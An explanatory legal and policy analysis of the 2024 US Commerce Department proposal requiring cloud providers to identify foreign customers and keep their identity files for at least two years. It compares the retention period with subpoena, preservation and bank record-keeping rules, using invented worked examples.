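# How long cloud providers would keep customer identity files under the proposed US know-your-customer rule

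## What a cloud identity file is and why investigators ask for it

A cloud identity file is a cloud provider's record of who a customer is. It covers the name and contact details the customer gave, how the customer paid, and what the provider did to check any of this. When the Commerce Department asked about the practice in 2021, commenters said US providers do not all collect the same data before opening an account, though most ask for at least an email address and a payment method.

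On 29 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed a common minimum in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), hereafter "the 2024 proposal". It would require US providers to identify their foreign customers and keep the resulting files for at least two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it. Whether two years is long enough depends on what investigators need the files for and how late they tend to ask for them.

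According to BIS, foreign attackers rent servers from US companies, use them to steal data, spy or target critical infrastructure, and then move quickly to other rented servers. The government struggles to follow them because registration is temporary and replacements are easy to find. Some attackers rent through foreign resellers, who "might not track identity", so a legal demand for the attacker's details may turn up nothing useful. BIS adds that these practices also make it harder to identify victims and help them defend their networks. An earlier presidential order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), says attackers move on "and destroy evidence of their prior activities" before officials can obtain information through legal process.

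Investigators may be unable to identify a cloud customer because the provider has erased accurate details it once held, or because the provider or reseller never asked for them or accepted a false name. A retention period helps only with the first problem, and BIS proposed identity checks to address the second. The background section of the 2024 proposal contains no cases or figures, so it does not show which problem is more common.

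### Infrastructure as a service and the parties to it

The 2024 proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software. A customer who rents a virtual server chooses the operating system and installs any programs they like, while the provider owns and maintains the physical machine. By contrast, customers of a web-based email service use software that the company has chosen. IaaS customers pay for the freedom to install anything, which is also useful to attackers.

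The definition is wide enough to include free trials and whole physical machines rented to a single customer. BIS also reads it to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and domain name resolution (which turns web addresses into numeric ones). The definition does not cover domain name registration, because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

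For example, a company in Ohio that owns a data centre and rents out virtual servers is a U.S. provider. A web designer in Lisbon who signs up, pays by card and rents one server from it is a foreign customer. She now has an account, which the proposal defines as a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS in which someone records the details of the transactions. A hosting firm in Warsaw that rents 200 of the company's servers and sublets them under its own brand is a foreign reseller.

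If a thief rents one of those 200 servers, the Ohio company's file will contain the Warsaw firm's name, card and email address. Only the Warsaw firm might have information about the thief, and only if it asked for it. If the Warsaw firm were in Texas instead, the proposal would treat it as a U.S. provider that had to identify its own customers, even if it owned no hardware.

### The identity file, the access logs and the content

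Three sorts of record build up around the thief's server, and they are easy to confuse.

The identity file concerns the person or company behind the account. It would exist even if the customer never switched the server on.

Each time the thief signs in to manage the server, the provider's access logs can record the time and the Internet Protocol (IP) address, the numeric label of the connection used. That address may lead investigators to an internet company that knows whose connection it was, or only to another rented machine.

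Content is whatever the customer stores or runs on the server: stolen documents, hacking tools, messages, databases.

The two-year retention period in the 2024 proposal would apply to the identity file. The only access log entries BIS included in that file are the IP addresses from which the customer accesses or administers the account, with the date and time of each visit. The file does not have to include content or logs of the traffic the server sends to other people's machines. A provider could therefore comply in full and, a year later, have no record of what the thief did with the server. Investigators would have to find that out from other sources, most obviously the victim's own systems.

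An inquiry often begins with the victim's systems. A company discovers a break-in and finds an unfamiliar IP address in its logs. The address belongs to a block that the Ohio company controls, so investigators ask the Ohio company who was renting the server at that address on that day. The identity file shows who that was, or at least who the customer claimed to be. Even a false name may come with a real payment trail or a login the customer carelessly made from home.

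### How investigators obtain subscriber records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs these requests in the United States. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual describes section 2703 of the act as "a code of criminal procedure" that federal and state officers must follow to compel disclosure from network service providers. The section covers, among others, any "remote computing service", a term for businesses that store or process data for customers, and companies that rent out servers do both.

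What an investigator must show depends on the kind of record. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the current text of section 2703, sets the strictest requirements for content, which takes a warrant or, for some stored material, a subpoena or court order and notice to the customer. The government can obtain records about a customer with a court order if it offers "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

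The government needs only a subpoena to obtain the short list of basic subscriber details in section 2703(c)(2). A subpoena is a written demand that a grand jury or an authorised agency can normally issue without first persuading a judge. The government need not tell the customer. This is the easiest and quickest way to compel disclosure. The fields that BIS chose for the identity file closely follow the list in section 2703(c)(2).

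| What a subpoena reaches under section 2703(c)(2) | Nearest field in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name, or every name a business uses |
| Address | Street address or principal place of business, plus the places of use |
| Telephone connection records, or session times and durations | Date and time of each access or administrative action |
| Length of service, start date and types of service | None |
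| Telephone or other subscriber number or identity, including any temporarily assigned network address | Telephone contact details; IP addresses from which the customer reaches the account |
| Means and source of payment, including card or bank account number | Means and source of payment, including card number, account number or virtual currency wallet |
| Not named | Email address |
| Not named | Beneficial owners (individuals who control the customer or hold at least 25 percent of it) |
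| Not named | Documents relied on, checks made and discrepancies resolved |

Five of the six statutory items have a counterpart in the proposal, and both texts use the words "means and source of payment". Section 2703 obliges a provider to disclose these details on demand, but not to collect them or keep them until somebody asks. A provider that never took a customer's address can answer a subpoena truthfully and completely without giving one. The proposal would add a duty to collect and keep such details.

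The statute's "temporarily assigned network address" would seem to cover the address that the provider assigns to a rented server, but the proposal's IP field concerns the addresses from which the customer signs in. An investigator who starts with the address of the attacking server, as in the Ohio example, would still need the provider's history of which account had which server address, and the proposal does not clearly require anyone to keep that history.

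An identity file also holds copies of identity documents, notes on how the provider checked them and the names of beneficial owners, none of which are on the subpoena list. Based on the wording of section 2703, an investigator would seem to need a court order or a warrant to get them from an unwilling provider. A subpoena might produce the name the customer gave but not the passport copy the provider checked it against.

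### What a preservation request can and cannot save

Subpoenas take time to prepare and court orders take longer, and a provider may routinely delete records in the meantime. Congress addressed this in 1996 by adding section 2703(f), which lets a government body send the provider a preservation request, a demand to keep existing records while it obtains a subpoena, order or warrant. The provider must then "take all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession". Investigators don't need a judge's approval to make the request, but it does not by itself entitle them to see the records.

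The hold lasts 90 days, and a renewed request extends it by "an additional 90-day period". Read literally, the text allows a total of 180 days, and it has no provision for a third period.

The most important limit for retention is the phrase "in its possession". Suppose the thief had rented directly from the Ohio company, opening the account on 1 March and closing it on 20 March, and that the company erases the details of closed accounts after 60 days, on 19 May. If the victim notices the break-in on 5 May and investigators send a preservation request the same day, the company must keep the file until 3 August, or until 1 November if the request is renewed. That is a reasonable amount of time to serve a subpoena. If the victim notices only in August, the company will have nothing left to preserve. Unless a forgotten backup survives, no preservation request, subpoena or warrant can recover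 a record that the provider has already deleted.

The existing tools work well when investigators reach the right provider early. A mandatory retention period is meant for cases where they are delayed because the victim was slow to notice or the trail ran through several other rented servers first. Under the 2024 proposal, the Ohio company would still have had the file in August and for at least a year and a half afterward.

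None of this solves the reseller problem. A preservation request to the Ohio company about one of the Warsaw firm's 200 servers would cover the Ohio company's own records, which identify the Warsaw firm and not the thief.

### The two executive orders behind the proposal

BIS was acting on instructions from two presidents. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the order with the line about destroyed evidence, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and securely maintain records about them. It also called for rules that would let the Secretary restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign persons, or for persons in particular countries, where there was a record of abuse. Trump's national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), announced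 that the order "closes a longstanding, critical, security loophole" in US cloud services, though it could not do that without those regulations.

The department took much longer than 180 days. It asked for early comments in September 2021, received 21, and published the proposal three years after the order. The proposal kept most of the order's list of records: name, address, payment details, email and telephone, and login addresses with times. BIS dropped the national identification number because it concluded from public feedback that verifying such numbers would unduly burden providers and was not necessary to establish identity.

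Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Two provisions in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) bear on cloud customers. One gave Commerce 180 days to propose that U.S. providers make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities and keep much the same records, in an attempt to deal with cases like the Warsaw firm in the example. The other gave it 90 days to propose that providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the demands of both orders in its 2024 proposal. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), likened the identity checks to the "know your customer" duties that already exist in other industries.

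Neither president specified how long providers should keep the records. The two-year figure was BIS's own.

A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final version. BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and expected to require compliance within a year of any final rule, but no final rule appears to have followed by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not yet enacted, though it relies on a copy from March 2025. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on a related subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but it amends the export control regulations, not part 7 of title 15, where the 2024 proposal would go. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* refers to one of the two orders, Executive Order 14110,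 as rescinded.

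## What the 2024 proposal would put in the file

Under the 2024 proposal, each U.S. provider would write its own Customer Identification Program (CIP), the procedures by which it collects, checks and stores customers' identities. The identity file is the record those procedures produce for each customer. Paragraph (d) of proposed section 7.302 covers what the provider must collect and check, and paragraph (e) covers what it must record and keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security would let providers choose much of the method, as long as it leads them to "a reasonable belief" about each customer's true identity.

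### The minimum fields

A provider would need a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number before opening an account. It would then add the customer's log-in history to the file over time.

An individual would have to give a full legal name, and a business every name it uses or has used. A hosting firm that rebranded after repeated abuse complaints, for example, would have to list its old name.

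The address field would cover where the customer is based and where it will use the service. An individual would give a home or business street address, or a military post office box if they have neither. A company would give its principal place of business and the jurisdiction whose laws it is organized under. A company registered in Malta, with a head office in Madrid and engineers using the service in Buenos Aires, would have to list all three.

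A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. A company with many small shareholders may have no one who reaches 25 percent, in which case the file would list only those with substantial control. BIS did not define "substantial control" and invited comments on what it should mean. A foreign beneficial owner would have to supply the same kinds of detail as the customer.

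The payment details can include a customer or transaction identifier as well as a card, account or wallet number. They may be more useful to an investigator than the customer's name, since a card or bank account leads to a bank that has done its own identity checks.

The last field is the record of log-in IP addresses and times. The proposal includes it among the details to obtain "prior to opening an Account", before any log-ins could have happened, so in practice the provider would have to keep a running log.

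Much of this wording matches the rule that US banks already follow (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*). Like a bank, a cloud provider would check the customer's details through documents, other means, or both. The bank rule gives examples, such as a passport, certified articles of incorporation, or a comparison with a credit agency's data, but the cloud proposal gives none. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal provides "insufficient standards" for what a compliant program would require.

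The timing of the checks is unclear too. The provider would have to have procedures for verifying customers before opening their accounts, but it would also have to set terms for using an account while the checks continue. BIS asked for comments on whether to allow this early access, which matters because an attacker may need a server for only a day.

### One complete file

The finished record has four required parts:

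- the identifying information about the customer and its beneficial owners;
- a copy or description of any document the provider relied on;
- the methods and results of any other checks;
- a description of how the provider resolved any substantive discrepancy.

Suppose that Skarvik Kart AS, an invented mapping company in Bergen, Norway, rents servers directly from the Ohio company in the earlier example. Ingrid Moe owns 80 percent of Skarvik. Lars Eide owns only 5 percent, but he is the managing director and runs the business, so he counts as a beneficial owner through substantial control. Five employees share the remaining 15 percent, and the file need not mention them. The Ohio company's file might look like this:

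| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifying information: company | Skarvik Kart AS, formerly Skarvik Oppmåling AS; street address of the Bergen head office; Norwegian company; will use the servers from Bergen and Tromsø |
| Identifying information: payment | Full number of the company's card; customer identifier at the card processor |
| Identifying information: contact | Administrator's email address; office telephone number |
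| Identifying information: first owner | Ingrid Moe; home address in Bergen; her email address and telephone number; will use the servers from Bergen |
| Identifying information: second owner | Lars Eide; home address in Tromsø; his email address and telephone number; will use the servers from Tromsø |
| Identifying information: access | 3 March, 08:14, IP address of the Bergen office; 3 March, 08:31, IP address of Eide's home connection; and so on for every visit |
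| Documents | Copy of an extract from the Norwegian company register; copy of Moe's passport; written description of Eide's passport |
| Other checks | Employee rang the number in the company register and reached Eide; test charge to the card succeeded; both owners replied to a confirmation email |
| Discrepancies | Card's billing address was in Oslo; Skarvik's accountant there confirmed paying its bills; provider accepted the explanation on 2 March |

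The entry on discrepancies could be the most useful one if a customer's identity proves false. A thief may supply a convincing name and passport but pay with a card whose billing address is in a different city. The provider's note about the mismatch would then give investigators an address to look into.

The nine rows are only the minimum, because paragraph (e) begins by requiring the provider to record "all information obtained" under its identification procedures. If the Ohio company chose to ask customers for a tax number or a photograph of their face, it would have to record that too.

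Providers would have to require customers to report any new beneficial owner, and periodically recheck the details on file. If Moe sold 30 percent of Skarvik to an investor, the provider would add the investor to the file. If she later sold the rest, her entry would apparently have to stay for as long as the account did, because the retention period depends on the account, not on who owns the customer.

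The proposal is less clear about what happens to the details of an applicant whom the provider turns away. In the preamble, which explains the rule, BIS describes collecting data from everyone who applies. But the four-part record is for a foreign customer or beneficial owner "buying from" a provider, and the proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts for an account. If the Ohio company rejects someone for showing a forged passport, that person has bought nothing. The company would have good reason to keep the forgery in case the same person came back under another name, but the minimum record does not clearly include it.

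### How the log-in entries make the file grow

Most of Skarvik's file would stay the same size for years, but the access entries would keep growing. If Skarvik's staff make 50 administrative log-ins a day, the file gains 18,250 entries a year (50 × 365), or about 73,000 over four years.

A year of Skarvik's log-ins would take up less than two megabytes, assuming 100 bytes each. But the records are sensitive because they show when Skarvik's people start work and where they connect from, and they could reveal that Eide spent a week in Singapore.

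The number of entries could be much higher or lower, depending on how a provider reads the IP field. The field covers the date and time of each "access or administrative action", and one log-in can lead to many actions, such as starting a server, adding a disk or changing a password. At ten actions per log-in, Skarvik would generate 182,500 action entries a year on top of the log-ins. Many companies also use software to start and stop servers automatically, and the proposal does not exclude automated actions.

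However, a provider could read the field's last words, "related to ongoing verification of such foreign person's ownership or control", as limiting which log-ins it must record. If it confirmed once a month that Skarvik still controlled the account, and relied on one log-in each time, it might keep 12 entries a year instead of 18,250. The phrase comes almost unchanged from *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), and the preamble does not explain it. An investigator would much prefer the full log, because a careful attacker may connect through other people's machines for months and use a home connection only once, which a monthly sample would probably miss.

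SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argues that continuous logging of this kind would be illegal because it would make providers use a "pen register", a tool that records the addressing details of communications, and using one requires a court order. That seems too broad a reading for a log of visits to the provider's own control panel. BIS believes that many providers already collect the fields on its list, and if SIIA were right, those existing records might be illegal too.

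### Copies, descriptions and missing numbers

The Ohio company kept a copy of Moe's passport but only a description of Eide's, and the proposal allows either. In the proposal's estimate of the burden on small businesses, BIS mentions only descriptions. It expects an employee to spend 20 minutes on average identifying a customer, checking the details and making the record, so it may have had fairly short notes in mind.

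Banks may keep a description too, but the eCFR text requires them to record the type of document, any identification number on it, where it was issued and any dates of issue and expiry. The cloud proposal has no such list, so a note such as "Norwegian passport, appeared valid" might be enough. If Eide's passport later turned out to be a forgery, a copy would give investigators a number to trace and a photograph to compare, but that note would give them neither.

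Banks must obtain an individual's date of birth and an identification number, which for a foreigner can be a passport number. The cloud proposal requires neither, and BIS dropped the national identification number that was on Trump's list. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) was among those that had objected to collecting national identification data, arguing that it would be hard to verify digitally around the world and that attackers would likely falsify it.

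These are fair points about stopping an attacker at sign-up, but weaker ones about what to keep. An identification number helps distinguish two people with the same name, and even a forged number can link accounts that one person opened with several providers. Omitting the number only partly protects honest customers if somebody steals the files, because a provider that keeps a passport copy has the passport number anyway.

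### Customers who are American, or seem to be

The proposal is aimed at foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The preamble and the rule text differ on how much to ask. In the preamble, BIS writes that a provider would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers, then verify only the foreign ones. The rule text applies the minimum fields to any "potential foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner". From everyone else, the provider would collect whatever information it had decided it needed to determine whether they are U.S. persons. Regulatory text normally prevails over a preamble, so Americans might have to provide much less than the preamble suggests.

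The rule stops applying to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners turn out to be U.S. persons. Two clauses provide for this, with different tests. Under one, the provider "determines" that they are U.S. persons after reasonable due diligence. Under the other, it "verifies" this with the same documents and checks that it uses for foreigners. A cautious provider would try to satisfy both, so it would check Americans' documents even though BIS writes that this verification is not required.

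*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024), from a trade association whose members include major cloud providers, argues that collecting and verifying everyone's details is the only way to separate Americans from foreigners, and that businesses would need to keep the results in case of an audit. Providers could face penalties if they can't show that they authenticated a customer's documents, so the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital privacy non-profit, expects many to keep copies of Americans' papers. CDT wanted the final rule to require providers to destroy these copies promptly after confirming the customer's status. BIS had asked whether to require secure deletion for accounts that only U.S. persons own and use. As it stands, the proposal would not require a provider to keep or delete a copy of an American's passport.

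CDT also points out that only a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate prove that somebody is a citizen or permanent resident. A driver's licence doesn't, because foreign visitors can get one. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because the proposal also counts "any person located in the United States" as a U.S. person. A Brazilian student who rents a server from her room in Boston is a U.S. person under the proposal, and so is an American citizen living in Brazil.

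The wide definition makes life easier for honest customers, but it may also help dishonest ones. A person in another country can appear to be in the United States by renting a machine there and connecting through it. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, predicts in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that malicious customers will use stolen payment details, false identities, networks of shell companies, or accounts bought from people who have already passed the checks.

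Suppose the thief in the earlier example signs up in the name of a dentist in Denver, using the dentist's stolen card and a scan of her passport. If the Ohio company makes reasonable inquiries and concludes that its customer is the dentist, the rule does not cover the account. The company then has no duty to record the payment details or log-ins, and no retention period applies. It would probably still have an email address and a card number, but it could delete them at any time. Skarvik would generate 18,250 entries a year, even though it has done nothing wrong.

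The thief would find it harder to keep an account outside the rule by using a company. A Delaware company is a U.S. person whoever owns it, but its account falls under the rule if any beneficial owner is foreign, so the thief would need an American to pose as the owner. According to the preamble, a provider would also have to start verifying the customer's identity if an American customer later took on a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner, though the provider would first have to learn of the change.

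The exemption for American customers weakens the case for the identity file more than any dispute over how long providers would keep it. The attackers with the most reason to hide would try to qualify for the exemption, and if they succeeded, a longer retention period would make no difference.

### Who may see the file

Paragraph (e)(3) would require each program to include methods for keeping the records from third parties, except where access is lawful or consistent with the rule. Access under a prosecutor's subpoena would qualify. The provider should also deny access to employees without a "need-to-know". At the Ohio company, the person who checks passports would need to open Skarvik's file, but the technician who replaces broken disks would not.

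The provider can protect the records with "encryption and/or other methods", so encryption is not strictly required. The chosen methods should serve three aims, which the proposal defines separately: confidentiality (keeping out people without permission), integrity (guarding against improper changes or destruction) and availability (giving authorised people prompt and reliable access). Integrity and availability matter for investigations, because a log that anybody could have altered is poor evidence, and an encrypted file is useless if the provider has lost the key.

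The limits need not apply when a provider shares security practices or "other threat information" with other U.S. providers or industry groups. This would presumably let the Ohio company warn its competitors about an IP address or wallet that an attacker had used. But the proposal does not define threat information or specify how much of a suspect's identity file a provider could share under that term.

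The proposal's definition of a Customer Identification Program (CIP) includes how a provider will "notify its customers about the disclosure of identifying information", but section 7.302 sets no requirements for when or how to do so.

CDT warns that files like these would make providers a target for some of the attackers the rule is meant to catch. A file with card numbers, home addresses and passport scans would be valuable to a thief, and a large provider would have many of them. The access controls in paragraph (e)(3) reduce that risk, but unlike collecting less data, they cannot remove it.

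### The separate report on AI training

An identity file stays with the provider until somebody makes a lawful demand for it, but section 7.308 of the proposal would require providers to report some transactions to the Commerce Department. A provider would have to report within 15 calendar days when it knows that a foreign customer's transaction has led or could lead to the training of a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The department would set the technical conditions for such a model in later rules, which it had not issued when CDT commented in April 2024.

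If Skarvik signed an agreement on 1 June to train a model that met those conditions, the Ohio company's report would be due by 16 June. Much of the report would come from the identity file: names, addresses, beneficial owners, payment details, email, telephone, and the IP addresses with their dates and times. The report would differ slightly from the file. It would have to name the "ultimate" beneficial owner, and for a corporate customer it would give the place the training request comes from instead of the place where the customer will use the service.

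In the rest of the report, the provider would estimate the number of computing operations in the training, give the expected start and end dates, and describe the customer's training practices and hardware. It would also describe how the customer protects the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and list any security incidents in the previous four years that exposed the weights or source code or did other serious damage. SIIA objects that providers don't have most of this information. They can normally see how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but would have to ask the customer about the rest.

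CDT objects to the file on privacy grounds but does not doubt that it is legal under the Stored Communications Act, because keeping a record discloses nothing to the government. The report, however, would give the government names, addresses and payment details without the subpoena, order or warrant that the act requires, and CDT argues that providers could not comply without breaking the law. It adds that the IP address records may require a court order rather than a subpoena. SIIA makes the same argument about the basic subscriber details.

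Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from keeping identity files if it ran a strong program against abuse of its services, but the provider would still have to make any reports required by section 7.308. It would therefore have to gather the identity fields for any foreign customer whose training it had to report. Section 7.308 also sets no limit on how long the department may keep what it receives, so the government could still have Skarvik's card number and log-in history after the Ohio company had deleted its own file.

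## The two-year retention period and when it would start

Under paragraph (e)(2) of proposed section 7.302, a U.S. provider would have to keep each identity file for "at least two years". This period would start when the customer's account "is closed" or when it "was last accessed". These dates can be months or years apart, and the proposal has no rule for choosing between them. Paragraph (e)(2) mentions only U.S. providers, so it may not bind foreign resellers.

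The only reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for the two-year period is that it "preliminarily determines" that law enforcement needs that long to obtain the records if an account comes under suspicion. That is a good reason to keep files after an account closes, but it would support one year or five equally well. BIS cited no investigations and gave no figures on how late requests tend to arrive.

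BIS did ask for comments on how burdensome two years would be, and on whether there were other ways to allow "both immediate and long-term access" to customer information. Its own cost estimate is little help in judging the burden. For each new account, BIS counted about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, with no separate item for storing, protecting or eventually deleting the file, so the estimate would be the same if providers had to keep files for five years.

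The proposal would require providers to keep customer identity files for at least two years, but it sets no maximum. A company could keep its files for 20 years unless another law prevented it. In 2021 the Commerce Department, the parent of the Bureau of Industry and Security, asked whether to limit how long providers must keep such records, as part of a question about European and Californian privacy law.

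### When last use and closure are months apart

The examples below assume that a final rule has adopted the proposed wording and is in force on all the dates given.

The web designer in Lisbon last signs in to her account on 10 June 2027. On 10 December 2027 the Ohio company closes the account because her card has expired. If the two-year period starts at her last sign-in, the company may delete her file after 10 June 2029, but if it starts when the account closes, the company must keep the file until 10 December 2029. A subpoena that arrives on 1 September 2029 would produce the whole file if the period started at closure, and possibly nothing if it started at the last sign-in.

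The wording somewhat supports the earlier date. A provider that has kept the file for two years after the last use has satisfied one of the two alternatives, and the word "or" seems to mean that one is enough. Because violations could carry criminal penalties, a court might also resolve the doubt in the provider's favour.

However, counting from the earlier date would make the mention of account closure nearly pointless, because people almost always stop using an account on or before the day it closes. It makes more sense to count from closure if the account has closed, and from last use if it hasn't. Both dates then have a purpose, and investigators get more time, which suits the proposal's stated aim of facilitating law enforcement requests. On this reading, the provider would keep the designer's file until December.

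BIS could have made clear which date starts the two-year period by adding "whichever is later". In the preamble it reverses the order of the dates, to "last accessed or closed", but does not choose between them. Summaries for lawyers and their clients repeat both dates. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* follows the preamble's order, while the National Law Review quotes the rule text. A cautious provider would count from the later date, since keeping a file for six more months costs little and deleting it too early could be a violation.

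### An account that still works after its file has gone

Suppose the company never closes the designer's account. She last signs in on 10 June 2027, and two years later the company deletes her file, which it could do if the retention period ran from the last use of the account. Her password still works, and on 20 August 2029 somebody signs in with it and rents ten servers, which are used to attack a hospital in September.

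The new sign-in would start another two-year retention period, ending on 20 August 2031 at the earliest, but it would not restore the records the company had already deleted. Investigators would get the IP address used on 20 August and any payment details the company still held for billing, but not the designer's street address or the company's notes on her passport. If a thief had stolen her password, the old file would not have named the thief, but it would have led investigators to the designer, who could have told them she no longer controlled the account.

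The company might not have to ask for her details again, because a provider must obtain the minimum fields before it opens an account, and this one was already open. BIS asked for comments on whether providers should have to collect the details again when a foreign person returns to an account after more than two years, which suggests that it expected some open accounts to have no file.

That is hard to reconcile with paragraph (f) of the same section, which requires a provider to periodically recheck the details customers have supplied. A provider can't recheck details it has deleted. One could therefore argue that it must keep the file for as long as the account is open, whatever paragraph (e)(2) allows. The proposal doesn't resolve this conflict. A provider could avoid it by closing each dormant account when it deletes the file, but the rule wouldn't require that.

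The proposal also defines an account but not what it means to access one. Suppose the thief sets up a server on 1 March 2027, pays for three years in advance and never signs in to the provider's website again, while the server goes on collecting stolen documents. If only sign-ins count as access, the two years would end on 1 March 2029 with the server still running. If the server's own activity counts, the two years would not have started by then.

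Customers can also connect directly to a rented server without using the provider's website. A provider that doesn't record those connections would not know the date of the last one, so it could not work out when the two years start. The proposal also doesn't specify whose access counts. A support worker who opens a dormant account to correct a bill might restart the two years without meaning to.

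### Ten-year accounts and departed owners

Skarvik, the Norwegian mapping company, opens its account on 3 March 2027, uses it every day and closes it on 3 March 2037. Because the last use and the closure fall on the same day, the text is clear that the Ohio company must keep the file until at least 3 March 2039.

The same retention period applies to all four parts of the record, so the company would keep its copy of Ingrid Moe's passport for twelve years, probably well after the passport had expired. The file would also contain the details of every card the company had obtained under its identification procedures. At the earlier rate of 18,250 a year, it would hold about 182,500 log-in entries as well.

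By contrast, if a thief opens an account on 1 March 2027 and closes it on 20 March, the company may delete the file two years and 19 days after the account was opened. Providers would therefore keep a loyal customer's opening documents almost six times as long as the thief's. There is some logic to this, because a criminal could take over an account in its tenth year, and investigators would then want to know who had opened it and how it was normally used.

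The result is harder to justify for owners who leave. If Moe sold all her shares in Skarvik on 3 March 2030, her home address and passport copy would stay in the file until 3 March 2039, nine years later, because the proposal has no separate trigger date for beneficial owners. Reading the duty to cover only current owners would also let a provider delete a customer's details as soon as the customer closed the account, which would defeat the purpose of a retention period.

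The provider might not know that a beneficial owner had left, because paragraph (f) requires customers to report only new owners. But section 7.304, which covers providers' reports to the department, is written as if customers must also report owners who leave.

The proposed rule does not specify how long a provider must keep a former owner's details if that owner's departure takes the account outside the rule. Suppose a Delaware company's only foreign owner sells their stake to an American in 2030. The customer and all its owners are now U.S. persons, and the proposal exempts such accounts. The provider might be free to delete the former owner's details at once, or it might have to keep them until two years after the account closed. If it could delete them at once, an attacker could end the duty to keep the file by transferring the company to an American accomplice.

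### Why banks keep some records for longer

Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, likened the proposed program to those that banks have had for many years, but banks keep records on a different timetable. Under the bank rule in the eCFR, a bank must keep identifying information for five years after the account closes. It must keep descriptions of documents, the results of other checks and notes on discrepancies for five years after making each record, even if the account is still open.

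The table applies both rules to Skarvik's ten-year account and the thief's 19-day account. The assumptions are that the provider completed its checks on Skarvik on 2 March 2027 and on the thief on 1 March 2027, and that each customer used the account until it closed.

| Record | Keep until at least: cloud proposal | Keep until: bank rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skarvik: identifying information | 3 March 2039 | 3 March 2042 |
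| Skarvik: documents, checks and discrepancies | 3 March 2039 | 2 March 2032 |
| Thief: identifying information | 20 March 2029 | 20 March 2032 |
| Thief: documents, checks and discrepancies | 20 March 2029 | 1 March 2032 |

Banks must always keep identifying information three years longer than cloud providers would under the proposal. But cloud providers would have to keep the evidence behind that information longer than banks must once an account has lasted more than about three years. A bank could discard its notes on Moe's passport halfway through the life of the account, while the Ohio company would have to keep them until two years after the account closed. For short accounts like the thief's, banks would have to keep everything for about three years longer.

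Banks have separate retention periods because of a dispute over an earlier draft of their rule. According to the Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*, the 2003 document that introduced the final rule, the draft would have made banks keep every record for five years after an account closed. Banks objected strongly, partly because they thought they would have to store copies of identity documents. Some suggested one to three years after closure, and others suggested five years from opening. Many wanted two years from the date they obtained the information, to match the rules on credit applications.

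The Treasury Department and the banking regulators still required banks to keep identifying information for five years after an account closed. They shortened the period for the other records because those records were "likely to have become stale" by then, and they let banks keep descriptions of documents instead of copies. They also noted that the new timetable was consistent with a general five-year requirement for financial records, which is still in the eCFR.

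Like the rejected bank draft, the cloud proposal would count the retention period for all records from the end of the account, but the period would be two years instead of five. The argument that old records go stale is weaker for cloud investigations than it may have been for banks. Although an old passport check reveals little about an honest customer's present circumstances, investigators can still use the number on a forged passport to link two accounts years later.

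The bank rule also shows how BIS could have made the phrase "or was last accessed" narrower. Banks generally count the retention period only from the date an account closes. The eCFR text adds the date an account becomes "dormant" as an alternative only for credit cards. Card issuers had complained that they might have to keep some records forever because credit cards have no fixed term. BIS may have had the same worry about abandoned cloud accounts, but it applied its alternative date to every account.

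BIS did not explain why cloud providers should keep identifying information for two years when banks must keep it for five, so commenters had no reasoning to assess. The proposal never mentions the five-year period. The difference may be justified, because a cloud file includes a log of the customer's movements that a bank's identification file need not contain, and a shorter period limits the harm if someone steals the file.

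### When an investigation is already under way

The proposal has no provision for extending the two-year period during an investigation, even if the provider knows that the police are interested in the account. Since two years is only a minimum, the provider could choose to keep the file longer, and other laws against destroying evidence might require it to.

Otherwise, investigators would have to send a preservation request before the provider deleted the file. In the thief's case, the company could delete the file after 20 March 2029. If investigators sent a request that day, the company would have to keep the file until 18 June, or until 16 September if they renewed the request.

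An automatic hold would do little to help investigators who have not yet traced an attack to the provider, unless it covered every customer's file. Those investigators would need a longer retention period to get more time.

### How a provider could avoid keeping the file

Under section 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider that runs an approved "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which is meant to catch attackers while they are using the service. The provider would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity details or unusual activity, and watch for them. When one appeared, it would respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to train staff, supervise resellers and update the warning signs as attackers changed their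 methods.

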